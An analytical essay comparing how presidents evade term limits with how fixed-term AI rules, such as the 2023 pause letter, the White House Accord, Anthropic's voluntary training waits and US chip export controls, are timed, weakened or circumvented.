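# How term limits are evaded, and whether fixed-term AI rules are evaded the same way

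## Presidential term limits and the ways around them

A presidential term limit is a constitutional rule that caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold the presidency. The ceiling in years depends on the length of a term as well as the number of terms, so a limit of two five-year terms, now a common formula, comes to ten years. In the United States the Twenty-Second Amendment, in force since 1951, bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice. Some constitutions let a former president return after sitting out a term. A few, mostly in Latin America, allow one term and no more. By the count of Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, more than 80 percent of the presidential and semi-presidential constitutions in force in 2020 contained some such limit. (In a semi-presidential system an elected president shares power with a prime minister.)

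Presidents who reach their term limit often look for a way to stay in office, and in this century they have mostly used steps they could present as lawful. This is usually called evasion, as opposed to openly ignoring the rule. Some rules for artificial intelligence also have end dates, such as licences that lapse and temporary bans. Presidential term limits are a natural comparison because presidents have dealt with such dates for two centuries.

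### Why bar a president whom voters want

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, call a term limit a precommitment, meaning a choice voters make now to restrict their own choices later. Elections already remove unpopular presidents, so a limit only matters when a majority wants to keep the one they have, and its purpose is to overrule that majority. The justification is that voters' judgement has become unreliable by then. The sitting president gets more coverage than any challenger and controls public money and appointments. Good challengers stay out of a race they expect to lose, and the familiar candidate comes to look like the only safe one. Voters who set a limit in advance accept that they will lose some presidents worth keeping, because they do not trust themselves to identify those presidents later.

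Defenders of term limits mostly fear one-person rule, because a president with enough years in office can fill the courts and agencies with loyalists until the bodies that should check him depend on him. A guaranteed exit also gives ambitious rivals a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting a coup, and it pushes parties to groom successors. Critics answer that limits are themselves undemocratic because they take a choice away from voters. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, observes that people both defend and attack limits on democratic grounds. Alexander Hamilton, who opposed a limit for the US president, thought it would remove experienced leaders just when an emergency called for them, and that an ambitious president near the end of his time in office might use a war as an excuse to stay. Simón Bolívar warned against long rule before he held office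 but asked for a life term in Bolivia once he did. The evidence on outcomes does not settle the dispute. In the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), the median score on a 100-point index of political rights and civil liberties is 65 for African countries that uphold their limits and 21 for those where leaders have evaded them. But strong parties and independent judges also make it hard for a president to overstay, so the gap doesn't show how much the limit itself contributes.

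Ginsburg and colleagues suggest thinking of a term limit as a default rule that holds unless somebody gathers enough support to change it. In their example, incumbency is worth ten percentage points of the vote, and a referendum can amend the constitution with two-thirds in favour. A president with 62 percent support would still win a majority without the incumbency advantage, but he has to leave because he falls short of two-thirds. A president with 70 percent support can get the amendment passed and stay. In effect, the limit raises the support a president needs to stay in office from a simple majority to whatever the amendment procedure requires.

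That account fits a president who follows the rules. It assumes that the 70 percent is real and that amendment is the only way to stay in office. Dixon and Landau explain why a president has strong reasons to look for other ways. If he complies, he will certainly lose his office, while any gain in reputation is uncertain, and a lifetime ban leaves him no later chance to be rewarded for good behaviour. They call this the "end game" problem.

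### Five methods

The most direct method is for the incumbent's side to amend the article that sets the limit, through the legislature, a referendum or both. A country can also adopt a new constitution, after which the incumbent claims that earlier terms no longer count (the blank slate theory). Courts can reinterpret the limit so that it no longer stops the incumbent, or strike it out altogether. An outgoing president can also keep control through a placeholder, an associate who formally takes over the presidency. The last method is to delay the election past the end of the term, usually on the ground that the country is too unstable to vote, and the incumbent stays in office until it takes place.

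The classification comes from *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, which Versteeg, Horley and colleagues published in the Columbia Law Review in 2020. They studied the countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, leaving out very small states and a few awkward cases such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, which has three presidents. In 106 countries, they found 234 terms that were the last a president was permitted and that had expired. They excluded any term still running in August 2018, so China's Xi Jinping is missing, although an amendment had removed his limit that March. A president who reached two limits in succession is counted twice.

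The authors then wrote a memo on each country from news reports and the scholarly literature, answering the same questions each time: how the leader had come to power, whether he tried to stay, by what method, how the public responded, and, if he failed, why. Failed attempts were harder to identify than successful ones, because politicians float ideas that go nowhere. The authors counted any formal step, such as starting an amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt. Where nobody took a formal step, they asked whether the incumbent had done anything concrete and whether the proposal had caused unrest, such as large protests or a campaign of intimidation. They therefore counted a Zambian president who dropped his amendment bill the day before it was due in parliament, but not an Argentine president who took no action while her supporters talked about a third term. Since every outgoing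 president has a favourite successor, they counted a successor as a placeholder only if people in the country widely thought he would be easy to control, for instance because he was a close relative or a novice.

They found 60 attempts. Six were meant to benefit a former or future president rather than the incumbent. In 46, the leader had first come to power through democratic elections, contrary to the popular picture of a general who declares himself president for life.

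None of the 60 cases involved ignoring the constitution outright, which is a change from earlier periods. Among the overstays since 1875 that Ginsburg and colleagues sort by method, nine presidents disregarded the limit or left no identifiable method, and another five relied on a coup, emergency powers or a suspended constitution. Versteeg and colleagues attribute the change to a newer kind of autocrat, who holds elections and wants to look law-abiding, combined with the clarity of the rule, which makes violations easy to see. They point out that China's government routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause without amending it, but did amend the constitution to let Xi stay. The result also depends partly on classification. Delaying an election comes close to staying in office in open defiance of the limit, but they treat it as nominal compliance because the president offers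 a reason and a court may endorse it.

### What the success rates can bear

Versteeg and colleagues sort the attempts by main method. The third column below shows their published shares, and the fourth shows the shares calculated from their counts.

| Method | Attempts | Printed share | Share from counts | Printed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 40 | 63% | 67% | 60% |
| New constitution | 5 | 8% | 8% | 100% |
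| Courts | 6 | 15% | 10% | 83% |
| Placeholder | 6 | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Delay | 3 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All | 60 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The printed shares add up to 106 percent. Three of them (63, 8 and 5) match the counts divided by 63 or 64 instead of 60, so they may be left over from an earlier tally. The introduction also gives the success rate for delay as about two-thirds, but the table gives 100 percent. One passage mentions five placeholder attempts, while the table lists six. The paper also reports that 25 of the 40 amendments succeeded, which is 62.5 percent, not 60. The 25 is probably right, because it brings the total to 40 successes in 60 attempts, which matches the printed 67 percent.

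These slips would matter little in a large sample, but in a cell of three cases, one reclassified election moves the rate from 100 percent to 67. Even if every case is coded correctly, a perfect record over a handful of attempts is weak evidence that a method never fails. A standard check is to find the lowest true success rate that would still give a one-in-twenty chance of a record at least as good as the one observed. For five successes in five, that rate is about 55 percent, since 0.55 to the fifth power is roughly 0.05. For three in three it is about 37 percent, and for the courts, with five in six, about 42 percent. The placeholder method succeeded in only two of six attempts, but its true rate could be as high as 73 percent.

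The table does not establish that a new constitution works better than an amendment. If every method succeeded 62.5 percent of the time, as amendment did, all five new constitutions would still succeed about one time in ten, and all three delays nearly one time in four. New constitutions, courts and delays together succeeded 13 times in 14, and at the amendment rate a record that good would occur only about one time in 75. Something probably does distinguish these methods from amendment, though the data are not enough to rank them. The nine attempts that combined two or more methods also all succeeded.

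The methods themselves may not explain the difference in success rates, because presidents choose the route they expect to work. A president who goes to court has usually made sure of the judges' support first, and one who can use two methods at once is likely to be strong already. Some failures are also easier to see than others. A failed amendment leaves behind a bill and often street protests, whereas a president who quietly sounds out the judges and is discouraged may leave nothing for a researcher to find. I expect the true success rates of the quieter methods to be lower than the rates in the table, but the table can't show by how much.

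The frequency of attempts to overstay is better established, because several teams have counted them. Versteeg and colleagues write that about one-third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, a figure that also appears in Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020), but their own count of 60 out of 234 is 26 percent. Dixon and Landau, citing the same study, put the rate at roughly 25 percent. In data going back to 1875, Ginsburg and colleagues found that 89 of the 352 leaders in a position to overstay tried to, which is also 25 percent. McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* found a rate of 30 percent among 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. A range of 25 to 30 percent is therefore safer than one-third. The rate varies widely, since Versteeg and colleagues report that about half of leaders tried when the strongest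 democracies are excluded.

Presidents' attempts to evade term limits succeeded in 71 of 89 cases (80 percent) since 1875, compared with 67 percent since 2000. Presidents may have become worse at it, but failed attempts from the nineteenth century are also harder to find, which could inflate the older rate. Presidents successfully evaded the limit in about one in five of all expiring terms since 1875 and one in six since 2000.

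### The picture in 2026

The Versteeg data stop in August 2018. A more recent worldwide figure comes from *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a July 2026 report by Grothe and Vaughan for Freedom House, the US organisation that publishes the index of rights and liberties mentioned above. The report finds at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed term-limit rules to remain in power or have benefited from such changes. It lists six presidents who in 2025 cleared the way to stay longer, one in El Salvador and five in Africa (Guinea-Bissau, Djibouti, Chad, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire).

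The 36 can't be compared with the 40 successes in the Versteeg data to find a trend, because the two figures count different things. Grothe and Vaughan count countries whose current leader has evaded a term limit, even if it happened twenty years ago, and exclude leaders who have since died or lost power. A leader who evaded three limits in a row counts once. They also leave out failed attempts, so their total can't be used to calculate a success rate. Their scope is broader in places. They discuss the removal of age limits for candidates, which Versteeg and colleagues do not list among their methods, and treat a move into another powerful office as a separate tactic, which they call "castling", after the chess move.

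More than 85 percent of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern Partly Free ones. This is compatible with the finding that most presidents who have evaded term limits since 2000 first won power in democratic elections, because the ratings describe their countries now rather than when they took office.

*Undermining Democracy*, a 2025 conference paper by Sert, Batista and colleagues, covers 428 presidential terms in 67 African and Latin American countries from 1988 to 2023. It examines how court rulings, legislative changes and referendums each affect the quality of later elections. Because these categories are based on which body approves the change, an amendment could count as either a legislative change or a referendum, and placeholders and delays have no obvious place. The dataset runs five years past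 the Versteeg cut-off but doesn't provide new success rates for the five methods.

The count of six for courts is perhaps the most outdated of the small categories in the Versteeg table. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes how term limits in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua were attacked through the courts, using human-rights arguments supposedly based on international treaties. El Salvador's ruling came in 2021, too late to be included in the table.

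## AI rules that run for a fixed time

The AI rules most like a presidential term limit are those that apply for a set period and then lapse. Few such rules exist, and proposals for them usually involve licences, moratoria or compute caps. AI companies agreed voluntarily to most of the dates they now follow.

### Licences, moratoria and compute caps

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Many licences expire, and the holder then has to apply again. Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on selling sensitive goods abroad, an export licence normally lasts four years, although the Commerce Department can set a different period. Licences to build or release an AI model are still only a proposal in the United States.

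A moratorium is a temporary ban. No government has imposed one on training AI models, although some local authorities have temporarily halted data centre construction. The best-known proposal, made in an open letter in March 2023, was for a pause of at least six months.

A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to train or run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. No country has a compute cap in force, though some draft treaties include one. Existing law uses compute figures for other purposes. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks, but may still train the model, which a cap would forbid.

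### What happens when the time runs out

If nobody acts, a president leaves office when his last term ends, and an exporter stops shipping when its licence expires. To continue, either one has to act before that date, for example by changing the constitution or applying for a new licence.

When a moratorium or a temporary compute cap ends, the developer under it is automatically free to resume the training it restricted, so the developer has no reason to resist the end date. It wants the rule to start late, end early or apply to someone else, for instance through a definition that covers a rival's models but not its own.

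| | Permission with an end date | Restriction with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Term of office, export licence | Moratorium, temporary compute cap |
| Party under the rule | President, licence holder | AI developer |
| Result if nobody acts | The holder loses a power | The developer regains a freedom |
| What that party wants | A later end | A late start, an early end or a narrower scope |
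| Who might prolong it | The holder | The regulator |

The difference comes from what the law allows by default. Selling advanced chips to China is forbidden and a licence temporarily permits it, whereas training a large model is allowed and a moratorium would temporarily forbid it. A government could reverse the default for very large models by banning their training and then issuing licences that expire. A licensed developer would then lose its permission on the end date, as a president loses office when the term limit is reached.

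Under a moratorium, the regulator resembles a term-limited president, because officials hold a power for a limited period and may look for reasons to keep it. Their motive is probably weaker than a president's, since officials usually keep their jobs when a moratorium lapses. They also have to win support for a renewal, while the companies only have to block it. No moratorium on AI training exists anywhere, so there is no record of how regulators would behave under one. The proposed ban on state AI laws would restrict governments instead, so the states would be waiting for it to end, and companies that prefer fewer rules would want to prolong it.

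Even a licence is an imperfect match for a term limit. Dixon and Landau's "end game" problem arises because a president in his last permitted term can't run again. An exporter can apply for another licence in four years, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust and is closer to a first-term president facing re-election. The closest match would be a non-renewable licence, which the AI rules adopted so far do not include.

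### Dated AI rules and promises as of December 2026

The table lists the main AI rules, promises and proposals with a set duration or deadline.

| Date | Item | Status | Duration or deadline | In effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licences to export advanced AI chips to China | Law | Normally four years | Yes |
| March 2023 | Pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Proposal | At least six months | Never began |
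| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promise | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Signed, no deadline reached yet |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Voluntary promise | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Yes |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Voluntary promise | 14 days for each new frontier model | Yes |
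| November 2026 | A similar wait for all frontier developers | Proposal | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | No |

The chip licence is the only item that has the force of law and the only one that grants permission. None of the items is a contract. The companies that signed the Accord will presumably sign contracts with the auditors they hire, but the company being audited would then be the client who could enforce the contract.

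Chip exports also show how much a firm's view of a rule can depend on whom the rule restricts. Sellers such as Nvidia want their licences renewed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants tighter controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-control bills that he supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei defends them on safety grounds, arguing that it is easier for American companies to slow down if their Chinese competitors are short of chips. Anthropic would also gain commercially, because the burden would fall on chip sellers and on its Chinese rivals.

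#### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors checking that developers followed them.

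The signatories also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new ...", and they said that point had come. Such a limit would be a compute cap that rises over time.

No major laboratory adopted the pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) still marked the end of the six months. By then the EU had strengthened its draft AI law and Congress had held hearings, but Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed, pointed out that no new laws had passed. The institute was now recommending that large accumulations of computing power be registered, and that developers have to prove a powerful system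 safe, secure and ethical to get a licence before deploying it.

The letter is therefore not a case of evasion, because there was never a rule to evade. It does show that the time proposed for a restriction can pass before the restriction takes effect, without developers doing anything. By contrast, a president still has to leave office if allies do not act on a proposed amendment to the term limit.

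Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks current models are worth studying for this purpose and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair objection to the letter's timing, but some of what the signatories wanted, such as auditors and new regulators, did not depend on having better models to study.

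#### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

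The September text had four commitments and no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a roadmap for technical safety controls and set up an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls. A report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the Accord nonbinding.

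The wording on the board review is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee meets in March could truthfully say it had aimed for January. The other deadlines are firmer but easy to meet. A company can comply by hiring an auditor on 31 December, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The roadmap is a promise to publish more dates.

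A duty begins on each of these dates, unlike the end of a term of office, when a power lapses, or the end of a moratorium, when a freedom returns. A company that dislikes the duty gains from every week of delay. Developers have the same incentive under the EU AI Act, and the EU has already pushed back some of the Act's dates.

#### Amodei's proposed wait

The last three items in the table come from Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO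 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that safety and security research is exempt and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait starts when training ends and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic therefore decides when the wait starts, which models it covers, and which research is about safety. On a literal reading, the company could also use a model for capability research before its training ends. There is no sign that it intends to, but a law with the same wording would let every developer do so.

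Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

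Both totals overstate the delay, because research continues during a wait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, a company that gave up all AI help for 14 days would still make about seven days' worth of progress. Anthropic gives up only its newest model, so the six short waits would delay its progress by at most about 42 days, and the longer ones by at most 180 to 270. Each wait would cause a longer delay if AI came to do most of the research, which is the situation Amodei wants the law to guard against.

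The gap between 14 days and 60 is to be expected from a company acting alone. The Straits Times attributes it to investors and the race with other laboratories. According to Parekh, Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days after each model could lose its lead. A law would impose the same wait on its American competitors, so Amodei risks less by recommending a long wait in law than by adopting one alone.

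### Dates and conditions

People often discuss these waits together with promises to pause if something goes wrong. Once a fixed-duration commitment has begun, anyone can work out its end date. A conditional commitment begins or ends when an event occurs, and somebody has to judge whether it has occurred.

In the same essay, Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes AI can be built safely, but he promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This conditional promise has no date, and it depends on the company's own leaders changing their minds. Anthropic dropped an earlier conditional promise to pause from its published safety framework. Another of Amodei's proposals for the law is also conditional. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the government would block models that reach certain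 capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a block would have no fixed length.

Anthropic's current pause in releasing new frontier models is also conditional, although "pause" suggests a fixed break. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development. According to Parekh, the company must improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, before it ends the pause.

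In 2025 the Future of Life Institute moved from dates to conditions, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A ban like this can't run out through inaction, as the six months proposed for a pause in 2023 did. But it could become permanent if scientists never agreed, and the statement leaves open who would declare that they had.

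Some commitments combine a date with a condition. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, and the signatories never specified what would end it. Anthropic's training delay has the same structure. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, it has used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic waited six weeks, but the company alone decides whether it has made enough progress to start pretraining.

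A developer's conditional promise to pause is harder to check than the end of a president's term, which anyone can see. The developer can conclude that the condition for pausing has not been met, or that the condition for resuming has, and an outsider without access to its models will struggle to prove otherwise.

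## Placeholders: chosen successors, subsidiaries and foreign data centres

A president who cannot change the term limit may still be able to pick a loyal successor, help that person win the election, and keep making the important decisions, either from another post or informally. If the constitution allows it, he can later become president again. He complies with the limit throughout, because someone else does hold the office. This strategy worked in only two of the six attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted.

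### Putin and Medvedev, 2008 to 2012

In 2008 Russia's constitution barred anyone from serving more than two consecutive terms as president, and Vladimir Putin was finishing his second. He had to leave, but he could run again after somebody else had served a term. He chose Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, as his successor. Versteeg and colleagues think Medvedev would have had no chance of winning without the endorsement of Putin, who was very popular at the time. Medvedev's lack of a following probably also suited Putin because it left Medvedev with little support to use against him.

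Medvedev won, and Putin became prime minister. This made him formally subordinate, because a Russian president can dismiss the prime minister. But observers considered Putin the more powerful of the two, citing the government's handling of that year's war with Georgia and the financial crisis.

At the end of 2008 Medvedev signed a constitutional amendment that lengthened the presidential term from four years to six. Putin returned as president in 2012 and won again in 2018. His four years as prime minister had made him eligible for two more consecutive terms, which now totalled twelve years instead of eight. A constitutional change in 2020 then reset his term count.

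Few presidents could copy this. Many constitutions bar a former president from returning to office, so he would have to govern through other people for as long as he wanted to keep power. The Yale law professor Akhil Amar has argued that even under the American limit, one person could hold power for up to sixteen years by alternating between the presidency and the vice presidency. But the partner in that arrangement would have to keep handing the presidency back. A leader who cannot return needs another post with real power, and in 2025 Togo's president moved into a newly created one.

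### How placeholders fail

Versteeg and colleagues attribute the poor record to a principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) struggles to control another (the agent) who is supposed to act for him. The successor depends on the patron's support before the election, but afterwards appoints the ministers and commands the army. The patron can hardly go to court to enforce a private promise of obedience.

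This account is sensible, but it doesn't fit the failures they describe. Their table lists four, and their text discusses three of them, in Kenya, Guatemala and Zimbabwe. In all three, the plan collapsed before the successor took office, so the successor never had the chance to turn on the patron.

Daniel arap Moi had governed Kenya since 1978 and reached his term limit in 2002. He first argued that the country should not hold elections until it had a new constitution, but gave up when leaders of his own party opposed the idea. He then pushed the party to nominate Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of a former president, who was in his early forties and new to politics. Moi thought Kenyatta could "be guided". More senior politicians, who had hoped to run themselves, left the party and joined the opposition behind Mwai Kibaki, who won. Kenyatta became president in 2013, but by then he was no longer Moi's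 ally.

In Guatemala, where presidents get a single four-year term, Álvaro Colom tried to pass the office to his wife, Sandra Torres. The constitution bars close relatives of the president from running, including relatives by marriage, so in March 2011 the couple announced a divorce. The electoral tribunal still rejected her candidacy. An appeal court ruled in her favour, but the Supreme Court kept her off the ballot because the couple had plainly divorced to get past the ban. Versteeg and colleagues write that Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only court to have halted an evasion attempt, which seems inconsistent with their own account of Guatemala.

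In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe also chose a successor, his wife Grace. The choice turned his party against him and led to his removal in 2017.

In these cases the trouble began before the successor had a chance to betray the president. A successor weak enough to control tends to be a poor candidate, and choosing one offends ambitious colleagues who were waiting for a turn. A popular president can still get a weak candidate elected, as Putin did, but Moi was unpopular by 2002 and could not.

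Azerbaijan, the second success in the data, is doubtful. A 2002 constitutional amendment put the prime minister next in line if the president died, and in 2003 Heydar Aliyev, who was seriously ill, gave that post to his son Ilham. Ilham won a fraudulent election that October. Heydar, who was being treated in the United States, died less than two months after Ilham took office. The family kept power, and Ilham removed the term limit in 2009, but Heydar can hardly have governed through him. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge that the case is close to an ordinary handover from father to son. Without Azerbaijan, Russia is the only success in five attempts.

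Medvedev is therefore the only placeholder they describe who had years to turn on his patron, and he stayed loyal. Angola and Bolivia are better examples of betrayal. José Eduardo dos Santos, Angola's president since 1979, handed over to João Lourenço in 2017 and stayed on as head of the ruling party. Within months Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company and his son as head of the sovereign wealth fund, and in 2018 he took over the party as well. In Bolivia, Evo Morales backed his former economy minister, Luis Arce, as the party's candidate in the 2020 election. Arce won, but the two men later fought over the 2025 nomination, and Morales lost control of the party.

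Both quarrels fit the principal–agent account, though neither president had left office because of a term limit. Dos Santos could have served another term when he retired, and Morales had resigned in 2019 after protests over a disputed election. The two cases are good evidence that a patron can quickly lose control of his successor, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Restrictions that name a company

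A government that restricts a named company has a similar problem, because the company can act through other companies it owns. The clearest examples are the American export controls on chips and other sensitive goods. Individual licences expire, but the controls have no end date, so they can be used to study how well a placeholder works against a restriction, but not how companies behave as a time limit approaches.

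The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has kept the Entity List since 1997. The list names foreign companies and other organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities, unless the bureau listed them too.

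The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains the problem with listing companies individually. Listed companies could create new foreign companies, and each one was outside the list until officials found it and published another rule to add it.

This Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other firms. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the business even though neither has a majority. The US Treasury had long used the same threshold for its financial sanctions, so many exporters were already checking for it.

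Ownership is an imperfect proxy for control. The bureau therefore told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that called for further checks. It also let affiliates apply for an exemption if they posed little risk of passing goods to a listed owner. Exporters took on much of the work that officials had been doing. They had to do more than look up a customer's name, and could be liable for shipping to a covered affiliate without a licence even if they didn't know who owned it.

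The rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) traces the suspension to a trade deal that the United States and China announced on 30 October. In return, China agreed to suspend for the same period its new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. The American suspension applied to affiliates of all listed companies, including those with no connection to China.

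The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the restrictions until 9 November 2026, and they return automatically the next day. The bureau estimated that the pause would spare exporters 245 licence applications over the year. This small figure excludes every sale that an exporter would have refused without applying for a licence.

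The restrictions did not return. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau gave no reason in the notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the US and China. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months at the same time.

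The US government suspended the ownership test in exchange for something it wanted more, so listed companies did not have to evade it. For their affiliates, the suspension is in effect a temporary permission, which the government has already renewed once.

The suspension matters less for the most advanced AI chips, because a different rule covers them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to any company whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, even if no official has put it on a list.

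Some doubt arose about that requirement after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader worldwide licensing scheme. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had created.

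### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can also use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet from a cloud provider, whose data centre may be in another country. In 2009 the bureau took the position that export controls did not cover this service, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls applied to the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore lawfully rent time on them in other countries.

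The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this in November 2026, which took effect on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

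Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule's terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also applies when someone later resells the chips or a data centre changes what it uses them for.

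"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips would reach this threshold. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. A centre that was already providing this much computing power to such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

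The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must also identify their end users.

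Diversion, which means sending chips on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them, was already illegal. Renting computing power was generally lawful, so only renting resembles evading a term limit. The two can be hard to separate. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports investigations in the United States and Singapore, but nobody has proved the suspicion. Even the legality of past rentals is now in dispute, because the bureau made claims about earlier data centre arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

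The bureau took more than four years after the first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, to deal with remote access in this way. Members of Congress had pressed for it, and the House has passed a bill by the Republican Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. An agency can suspend its own rules, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, whereas a statute would be harder to trade away in a negotiation.

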